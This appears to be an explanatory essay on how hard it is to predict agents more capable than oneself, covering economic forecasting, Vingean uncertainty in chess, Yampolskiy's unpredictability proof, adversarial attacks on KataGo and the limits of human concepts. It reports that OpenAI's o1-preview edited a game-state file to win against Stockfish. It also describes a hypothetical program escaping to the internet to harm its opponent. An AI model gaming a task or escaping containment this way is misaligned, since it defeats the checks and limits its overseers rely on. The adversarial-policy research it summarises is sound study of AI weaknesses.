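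The economist's data were correct, and more data from the same decades would only have increased the government's confidence. The rule depended on what people expected, and the policy changed their expectations. Lucas wanted economists to model how people make decisions in order to work out how a new policy would change behaviour. That is sound advice, but these models can still be wrong about how people decide.

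Something similar happened in the United States. In the 1960s, many economists thought that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Later that decade, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned that this would stop working once people expected the inflation. By 1975, inflation was about 9% and unemployment 8.5%. A jump in oil prices was partly to blame, so the episode did not test their warning in isolation, but Friedman and Phelps had made a good pattern prediction. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek attacked a related belief, that governments can guarantee full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He conceded that it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong statistical support, but he still considered it false and harmful.

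### An AI among people who adapt

An AI that predicts people faces the same difficulty if they can respond to what it does. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly train and test AI against a world that does not react. They call the extreme product of this approach a solipsistic superintelligence, which might anticipate everything except how others respond to its release.

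Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI booking services in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and other programs raise prices because demand looks high. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get a meal, although every system has done its job well. Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability can make this problem worse, because the harder an AI exploits a past regularity, the more reason it gives others to change their behaviour, and the sooner the regularity disappears.

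Training on past data does not solve the problem of people reacting to forecasts, but their reactions do not always make prediction impossible. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the effects of publishing a forecast. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when the predicted price is higher, so that the actual price is 12 dollars minus half the forecast. A forecast of 10 dollars leads to a price of 7, and a forecast of 4 leads to a price of 10. But a forecaster who knows how farmers react can publish a forecast of 8, which leads to a price of exactly 8.

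This works only if the forecaster knows the reaction and the reaction is gradual enough. If everyone avoids a restaurant that an AI predicts will be full, and everyone goes when it predicts empty tables, neither prediction can come true. Other AI systems trying to outguess the forecaster may also change their reactions as soon as it has learned them. Trivedi and colleagues describe such adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", which is close to Hayek's view of what economists can know.

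In some cases, more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. Suppose a bank is sound but could not repay all its customers on the same day. If a trusted AI predicts that the bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money and it fails, but if the AI predicts that it will survive, they leave their money there and it does. The AI would therefore be deciding what happens to the bank as well as predicting it.

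## A chess player against a stronger engine

Chess lacks most of what makes an economy hard to predict. It has only two players, both can see the whole board, and the rules stay the same. Even so, a club player facing a modern engine usually cannot predict its next move with confidence, but can predict that the engine will win.

### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write about minds better than his own. He published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence, but never wrote the sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. He did try something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes Vinge's account.

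Authors can partly get around the problem by spending a week on a reply that a character gives instantly, and by making the character's guesses come true. But they cannot write down an idea they are unable to think of.

Arbital distinguishes Vinge's principle, the rule about predicting more capable agents, from Vinge's Law, the rule about fictional characters. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known all its moves in advance. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because people can learn to play it perfectly.

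As a chess engine gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty.

### One point in a hundred games

Chess players measure the second kind of confidence with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the opponent's rating is *D* points higher than the player's, the player's expected score per game is

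E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings, *D* is 0 and the player expects half a point. With a gap of 400, the expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. With a gap of 800, it is 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about 1%. Over a hundred games at that last gap, the weaker player can expect about one point, from one win or two draws, but cannot predict the engine's next move in any of the games.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Elo ratings of about 2,500 for a grandmaster and about 3,500 for AlphaZero, a chess program DeepMind revealed in 2017. At those ratings, the grandmaster would be expected to score about one point in 317 games. That figure is an extrapolation, because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, but AlphaZero would clearly win a match.

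A person who doesn't know how the pieces move could do this calculation, because it uses only past results. It therefore assumes that both players will keep playing much as they did when they earned their ratings. It also assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength.

### An opponent that moves at random

Any club player would beat an opponent who picks legal moves at random, even though those moves are harder to predict than an engine's. So confidence about who will win does not come from uncertainty about the moves. Arbital makes the comparison exact with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the player writes down a probability for every move it might make. RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player is therefore exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but expects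 a much easier game.

Suppose every position has a move that appears to give away a piece. The player suspects the move is a mistake but cannot rule out a good sacrifice, so assigns it a probability of 5%. Deep Blue will make such a move only if it calculates that the sacrifice works. RandomBlue makes it one time in twenty, whether or not the sacrifice works. Over 40 moves, the chance that RandomBlue gives away at least one piece is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

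When Deep Blue plays a move the player thought unlikely, the player should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably found something the player missed. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just bad, so the player should expect to do better.

A famous surprise of the first kind came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

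### How programmers could trust Deep Blue

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves, so they did not have to rely on past results alone. The program worked through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, and scored the positions it reached. It assumed the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose that after move A, the opponent's two best replies lead to scores of +5 and −3 for the program, while after move B they lead to +1 and 0. The program plays B, because B's worst result is 0 and A's is −3.

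Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee which positions would arise against Kasparov, but they knew that the program would always steer towards positions it scored highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI alignment since the early 2000s, describes this in *Vingean reflection* as a well-justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win. He uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a system in this way without knowing exactly what it will do.

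The argument depends on the scores being accurate. If a program gives a high score to a lost position, its search will steer towards that position just as efficiently. Deep Blue's team designed its scoring rules by hand, with advice from grandmasters. In AlphaGo, a neural network learned to score positions from a very large number of games, and nobody wrote down the reasons for its scores. Dean points out that AlphaGo is built from fairly standard parts, and one of its engineers called it "really a very, very simple program". The engineers understood how AlphaGo searched far better than they understood why its network scored one position above another.

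### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Vinge's principle into a general proof about superintelligence. As Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines it, unpredictability is people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
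2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

Step 1 of the proof has to cover all of the system's decisions, because predicting only some of them would not make anyone as smart as the system. The proof therefore rules out only perfect prediction. Suppose a player can guess an engine's move nine times out of ten. In a game of 40 moves, the player will miss four on average and will predict the whole game correctly only about 1.5% of the time. Missing those four moves can be enough to lose every game.

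People find much of AlphaZero's play familiar. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, it rediscovered openings that people had used for hundreds of years, and experts can usually explain why its chosen move was a leading candidate. Researchers have also taught grandmasters some of its less familiar concepts. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can predict a superintelligence better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that a coarse model can predict some processes whose exact behaviour can only be found by running them step by step.

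Step 2 holds in chess because anyone who can name a move can play it. In other fields, acting may take more than knowing what to do. For example, a nurse may know exactly what a surgeon will do next without being able to do it.

Step 3 is the weakest, because it ignores how the person arrives at the prediction. If an engine uses no randomness, a second computer running the same program for the same number of steps will give the same move, and a person can read it off the screen without knowing the rules of chess. A reader of Arbital's page objected that one could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A copy on a similar machine could repeat three minutes of its search in three minutes, but a person working through one position a minute would need about 68,000 years.

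Neither method makes the person better at chess. The person and the computer together match the engine, but the definition in step 4 only requires a superintelligence to be smarter than any person, not smarter than a person with a copy of it, so the contradiction disappears. Arbital states the principle more carefully, saying that the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". Copying is harder outside chess because the copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, and nobody can fully reproduce the inputs of an AI that deals with people. The prediction also has to arrive before the original acts.

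Even without a copy of a much stronger engine, a player with a week to think may find the move it chose in a hundredth of a second. Checking a move can also take far less skill than finding it. Many players who would never find a forced checkmate in six moves can follow one when shown it. People might likewise be able to approve or reject an AI's plan that they could not have predicted, if they can recognise whether it would work.

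A weaker claim still holds in domains where people can carry out any move they can name. If a person performs worse than some agent with the same time and tools, that person cannot predict all of the agent's moves. The moves the person fails to predict must also matter enough to explain the difference in results.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. Even his original claim would not establish this, because one can know something about every action without predicting any of them. If an engine can only choose from a correct list of legal moves, it will never make an illegal one, however well it plays. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. But engineers only have to deal with the program they build, and they can try to design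 it so that they can prove what they need to know about it, although this is very hard for a large neural network.

### Why the engine will not knock the board over

A player can know that an engine will win without knowing what else it might do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. A strong chess engine is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but it is easy to contain in the physical room, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

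In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that the observer does not, and uses them in strategies that the observer would not recognise as successful even after seeing them. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know that a liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates inside a coil, or that a compressor can then push that heat outdoors. Chess engines are not uncontainable in this way, since a novice can know all the rules of chess and recognise checkmate.

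The novice is confident that the engine will only make moves on the board, without having considered every line of play it could find. This is because people built the engine to output only legal moves, search only board positions, and score only those positions. None of this depends on how well it plays, so the novice could be equally confident about an engine a thousand times stronger.

An AI system with more ways to act gives no such assurance. In 2025, Palisade Research published experiments in which language models were told to beat the chess engine Stockfish and could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview was far weaker than Stockfish at chess, but in some runs it edited the file that recorded the position so that its side was winning.

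Yudkowsky imagines a more extreme case, in which a noughts-and-crosses program uses its circuits as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. No ordinary program would do this, but the example shows that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that richer domains are more likely to contain rules that people do not know, and it counts human psychology among these domains. Even an AI that can only produce text can influence the people who read it, and no one has a complete list of what words can lead people to do. Restricting an AI's outputs therefore gives strong assurance only where its designers know what those outputs can cause.

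Some limits hold in every domain. The Effective Altruism Forum post points out that a superintelligence would still need energy and could not violate conservation of energy. Yampolskiy quotes a similar reply by Bostrom to Vinge's view that the future beyond superintelligence is unknowable. Bostrom thought we might predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences from economics, and much more from the values their makers gave them. These are reasonable grounds for pattern predictions, but they reveal less about which strategies are possible. Air conditioners were consistent with conservation of energy in the eleventh century too, though nobody then knew how to build one.

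A stronger player can also lose if the handicap is large enough. The same post estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500 and a grandmaster should beat it easily. This extrapolates a long way from a rough rule, and an engine trained to play without its queen would probably do better. But the principle is sound, and a match in Go has since tested it.

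Arbital suggested that a superhuman Go program might win even if the best human player began with a two-stone advantage. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had that advantage against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and won the match 2–1. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won it by 11.5. Superhuman play did not make up for two stones in this match, but three games are little evidence, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move while Shin had five hours for the game.

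### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Shin won by playing Go extremely well, but other opponents have beaten KataGo without a handicap while playing badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. KataGo chooses moves using a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacking program, which they call an adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, it moved on to later versions, and then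 to versions that searched more.

When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to estimate how KataGo would reply. It had no access to the network's weights, but it could run the network on any position to see which moves it rated highest. By consulting this copy, the adversary predicted many of a stronger player's moves without matching that player's skill, a possibility that Yampolskiy's third step does not account for.

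The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games, so they trained another one.

The second adversary encourages KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a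 good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. If the Elo formula applied, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which beats the best professionals. But no set of ratings can place the adversary above KataGo, KataGo above amateurs, and amateurs above the adversary. The formula works well for ordinary opponents but fails here because the adversary was designed to find positions that were rare in KataGo's training. This is a clear example of the uneven ability that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect of AI.

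People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

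KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. For one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, so that each learned from the other's latest improvement. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which handles distant parts of the board differently. They then trained a new attack against each defended program.

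| Defence | Games won by the new attack | Positions examined per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. After nine rounds of training, the defended program could beat every earlier adversary. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, and only 4% when it examined 4,096.

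All the attacks in the table rely on rings that differ slightly in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, and novices can learn to defend against all the attacks. KataGo's developer similarly commented on *Beyond the Board* that it isn't worth reading much into the particular variant an adversary happens to find. The programs appear to have learned to handle the rings they met in training without learning a general rule. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays against copies of itself may seldom meet an opponent that tries to exploit a ring.

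They also found an attack that doesn't use rings. Their "gift" adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has since improved. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists vulnerability to such attacks among the known flaws of programs trained in this way. It adds that another superhuman program, ELF OpenGo, often misplayed ladders, a simple pattern that beginners learn. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, as saying that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were stupid,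 even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. This was a livestream remark, not a test result, so it is only weak evidence that the weakness remains.

The adversarial programs had advantages that people may not have against a more general AI. They could query KataGo's network as often as needed, and it did not change while they trained. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their programs did.

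## Quantum physics and the limits of human concepts

The ring attack on KataGo was hard to find but fairly easy for people to understand once they had seen it. No demonstration, however, could make a bacterium understand medicine. If some truths are beyond people in the same way, an advanced AI might act for reasons that nobody could follow, however well it explained them.

Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people almost surely have limits of this kind. Others reply that language and science took people out of the bacterium's position long ago.

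### Why people may lack some concepts

Wolpert starts from the rarity of abstract intelligence. Many species have eyes, immune systems and the ability to pick out one voice in a crowd, all of which depend on complicated mechanisms, but only one species has produced physics. Wolpert doubts that this is because the necessary brain takes longer to evolve. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the drawbacks of abstract thought usually outweigh its benefits. In evolutionary terms, he writes, "it is stupid to be smart". The brain uses more energy for its weight than any other organ except the heart and liver.

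Human ancestors lived by hunting and gathering in African forest and savanna. Selection would not have given them mental abilities that were neither useful there nor by-products of useful ones. If a complete account of physical reality requires such an ability, people lack it. Wolpert takes working memory, which holds only about seven items at once, as a sign of how little selection provided.

Nobody knows whether a complete account needs an ability that was useless on the savanna. The same reasoning, applied 50,000 years ago, would have suggested that people could never develop quantum mechanics, because it doesn't help with hunting either. Wolpert responds to this difficulty by saying that thought and technology built on each other, as writing and mathematics led to better tools, and better tools to more mathematics. But he suspects that this process has only enlarged the abilities people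 started with, without adding any new kinds.

Wolpert gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, which cannot understand any theory of matter or even the question of what matter is made of. It has no notion of asking a question at all. People find questions and answers indispensable for learning about the world, and Wolpert wonders whether understanding reality also requires something else, as basic as a question, that people cannot imagine.

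Much ordinary ignorance does not raise this worry. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question. Mathematicians can likewise state exactly which proofs a given set of axioms does not allow.

Wolpert's main candidate for a hidden limit is the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human speech has the same form. He argues that it would be very lucky if a format people developed for talking round a campfire fit the whole of reality. He imagines ants with a theory of the universe made up of pheromone trails, which covers everything ants can detect but little else.

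Finite strings of symbols seem much less confining than pheromone trails. Mathematicians reason about infinite objects, and some study logics whose sentences are infinitely long. Wolpert replies that they still do so in finite sentences, which only refer to the infinite structures. This is true, but referring to a structure may be enough to work out its properties. He also admits that his own essay is a finite string, so it may leave out whatever would refute it.

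### Are humans one more draw from the same set?

Wolpert backs up the evolutionary argument with a statistical one, which he calls crude. Take every other species that has ever lived, and ask whether it has all the mental abilities it would need to understand physical reality. The answer is no each time, because human science contains ideas that no member of the species could grasp. Only the human entry remains blank. Wolpert suggests filling it in with something like the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If *n* trials have all had the same result, the rule gives the probability that the next one will have it too:

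(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of this result, and that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* such results in a row is then the average of *pⁿ* over those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + 1 in a row is 1/(*n* + 2), and dividing the second probability by the first gives the rule. After one trial, it gives 2/3. After a billion species, it gives odds of a billion to one that humans are deficient as well.

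This calculation is valid only if nothing known in advance distinguishes the next trial from the others. Humans have a written theory of physics, but applying the same rule to the billion species without one would have given odds of a billion to one against it. Since having physics is closely related to the ability in question, humans are not an ordinary draw from the set.

The answer also depends on which species are in the set. If it includes only other species with written mathematics, *n* is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, which is just the starting assumption. A billion species also don't count as a billion independent trials, because they inherited their nervous systems, or their lack of one, from shared ancestors. If they amount to ten independent trials in the evolution of intelligence, the rule gives 11/12, or about 92%.

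Another problem is that Wolpert counts each species as failing because humans understand something it does not. The most capable species on any planet would find that all the others fall short of it, whether its own understanding was complete or had barely begun, so this finding tells it very little about itself. The argument still shows that complete understanding is not common among evolved minds, so anyone who thinks humans are capable of it needs a particular reason to think so.

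Wolpert also argues that the range of mental abilities across all living species has grown over evolutionary time and that, if it keeps growing, future organisms will have mental abilities that no present species has. That is plausible, but a new ability need not bring new understanding. For example, people understand how bats find their way by echoes, even though people generally don't navigate that way themselves.

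### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn described a similar limit in 1989. He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure therefore depends on the kind of mind. Dogs are closed to the properties of electrons, though electrons are natural and people can study them.

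McGinn thinks people are in the dog's position when it comes to consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains the link between brain and experience, but people cannot form a concept of it. He later suggested that this is because people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this sense.

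The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that any finite mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". He considered the idea of a mind without such limits incoherent. If he was right, every AI has limits too, though an AI with a different structure might have different limits. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond what he calls the human science-forming faculty. He regards the existence of cognitive limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

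Brains have limits, but this does not show that any particular truth is beyond them, or that people lack concepts rather than just speed or memory. Vlerick (2017) points out in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that it remains unclear exactly how human genes constrain scientific theories, and that this vagueness often leads people to conclude without good reason that some truths are beyond human understanding.

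Other philosophers have doubted that it makes sense to speak of truths people cannot conceive. Thomas Nagel answered them in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and know a good deal about the world, but they will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If they were the only people in existence, relativity would still be true and still be beyond them. If one of them guessed that the world had aspects they could not conceive, the guess would be meaningful and correct. Nagel then imagined beings who stand to ordinary adults as those adults stand to the nine-year-olds. Such beings could truthfully say that some things are beyond us, and that would be true even if the beings did not exist.

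This is a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but it does not show that such higher beings are possible, or that there is anything they could understand that people cannot. It also depends on the assumption that the nine-year-olds would never reach relativity, even with many centuries, writing and one another's help.

### Having a theory and grasping it

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that the case for closure conflates several different limits. People have representational access to part of the world if they can build an accurate theory of it. They have imaginative access if they can also grasp the theory intuitively. They can have the first without the second.

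One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but its corners and edges are easy to count. Copying a square, moving the copy in a new direction, and joining each corner to its copy makes a cube, with 2 × 4 = 8 corners and 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Doing the same to a cube makes a tesseract, with 2 × 8 = 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges, although the direction of the move is impossible to visualise.

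According to Boudry and colleagues, McGinn claims that people lack the first kind of access to consciousness because the correct theory is inaccessible to human intelligence. But the evidence he gives, how confused people feel when they think about the subject, is about the second kind. People can be confused by a theory and still use it successfully.

Another distinction is between bare brains and brains with scaffolding, such as tools and other people. No scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but the scientific community does collectively. Hayek also overlooked such help in his argument about brains.

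Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and wrote a report on human prospects. The aliens reasoned that because people evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, they would never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changed. People have since come to understand both, though human biology has changed little.

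The story shows that scaffolding is easy to underestimate. But the aliens' mistake is easy to see because they knew what they expected people to miss. If they had listed ten theories and people had since found three, a human reader who knew only those three would still think the report had failed, even though people had missed the other seven.

Boudry and colleagues also expect a limit on understanding to feel more like a swamp than a wall, with every step taking more effort than the last but no particular step being impossible. The physicist Max Planck observed that each advance in science makes the next one harder. This plausibly describes how research slows down in areas that people have already entered, but nobody would notice getting stuck in an area they had no concept of.

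Finally, they argue that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to a solution. McGinn would need to know a great deal about consciousness to be sure that people can never understand it. This is a strong objection to him, but it barely applies to Wolpert, who names no particular mystery and says only that there probably are some. And his opponents cannot show that some combination of tools will always be enough.

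### What quantum mechanics shows

Quantum mechanics is a good test of these distinctions because it is extremely accurate and very hard to picture. It describes light, electrons and other things at very small scales. Physicists have used it to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism, and the result agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion.

Quantum theory assigns each possible event a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the event's probability. If an event can happen in two ways and nothing records which one occurred, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. Suppose an electron can reach a detector through either of two slits, and the amplitude for each route has a size of 0.1. With one slit open, the detector has a 0.1², or 1%, chance of registering the electron. With both open, the chance is (0.1 + 0.1)², or 4%, if the amplitudes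 have the same sign, and (0.1 − 0.1)², or zero, if they have opposite signs, whereas common sense suggests 2%. Experiments confirm that opening a second slit can stop electrons from reaching a place they reached before. Amplitudes are actually complex numbers, so the chance can be anything from zero to 4%.

Anyone can learn to do this sum, but it is much harder to say what the electron is doing on the way. Older theories are easier to connect with familiar pictures, such as a ball in flight, but no everyday object has an amplitude. Physicists also disagree about which kind of mathematical object best represents the state of a quantum system. Most use vectors that behave like waves, while a few use Wigner functions, which give the same predictions and resemble ordinary probabilities, except that they can be negative. Boudry and colleagues quote Richard Feynman, a leading expert on quantum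 mechanics, as saying that nobody understands it.

They nevertheless think that intuition can improve. Students first learn to think of the atom as a tiny solar system, then find out where that picture fails and replace it with a better one. A beginner has to trust the mathematics, whereas an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before being able to say why. Some of the strangeness also turns out to be familiar from elsewhere. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the narrower a particle's range of possible positions, the wider its range of possible momenta. Something similar is true of all waves, and is why a very short burst of sound has no definite pitch. If Δ*x* is the spread of a wave's position and Δ*k* is the spread of its wavenumber, which measures how tightly the ripples are packed, then

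Δx Δk ≥ ½

In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum *p* is its wavenumber *k* multiplied by a constant, ħ. Multiplying both sides of the inequality Δ*x* Δ*k* ≥ 1/2 by ħ gives Heisenberg's principle, Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2.

Conitzer, who compared people's position to that of ants, draws the opposite lesson from the same theory. He writes that it seems to be "somewhat at the limits of what human beings can comprehend", because a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding. He takes this as some evidence that important things may lie entirely beyond human understanding.

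Both sides largely agree about the facts. Conitzer's evidence concerns intuition, and Boudry and colleagues accept that even experienced physicists may never have a complete intuitive grasp of quantum theory. How much this lack of intuition matters depends on the task. An engineer can design a transistor without being able to picture an amplitude, and physicists could likewise check a calculation behind an AI's plan. Intuition matters more when nobody knows which calculation to try, because experts use it to choose. An AI with better intuitions about the quantum world could therefore make discoveries much faster than people, though people might still be able to check them.

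Quantum mechanics is not a theory beyond human reach, because people found it, but that is weak evidence that they can find every other theory. Boudry and colleagues are encouraged by how people got used to ideas that once seemed absurd, such as that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space. These examples show that a theory can baffle people without being beyond their reach, so bafflement is poor evidence that it is. But because the examples include only theories people were able to find, they can't be used to estimate how many theories people can't find.

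Wolpert suggests that things people cannot conceive of might still affect what they observe. For example, quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of where an electron will land, but a more capable mind might be able to predict the exact spot. Experiments based on a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964 have narrowed this possibility. Given some plausible assumptions, they rule out any hidden cause whose influence travels no faster than light. People would therefore already know something about the more capable mind's theory, provided it used causes and probabilities as people understand them.

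### Deutsch's universal explainers

Boudry and colleagues raise the possibility that other animals resemble adding machines, which can do only one kind of task, while people resemble general-purpose computers. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he maintains that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that aspects of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

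Deutsch considers the possibility that some other mind understands what people cannot. If its advantage is only speed or memory, he argues, people can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If the advantage is of another kind, then part of the world can be explained only to superhumans. Deutsch considers this equivalent to appealing to the supernatural, and says that anyone willing to accept it might as well have kept the myth of Persephone.

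In that myth, winter comes because Persephone has gone to the underworld. *Book Review*, a summary of his book, reports that he considers an explanation good if it accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. The myth is easy to vary, because the absence of another goddess would explain winter just as well.

The first half of the dilemma relies on the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other machine of its type, given the right program. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a blog post sympathetic to Deutsch, derives his claim about people from this thesis. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow any program, so if an alien mind is a program, a person could in principle work through every step of its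 thinking and get the same answers.

But someone who works through Deep Blue's calculations by hand gets its move without learning to play chess, and the same would be true here. A commenter on the LessWrong post says that, with endless time and paper, they could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result. Another says that in such cases the understanding must belong to the person and the pencil together. Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. But Einstein could read his notes back and reason further with them, which a person in the middle of a program with trillions of steps could not do.

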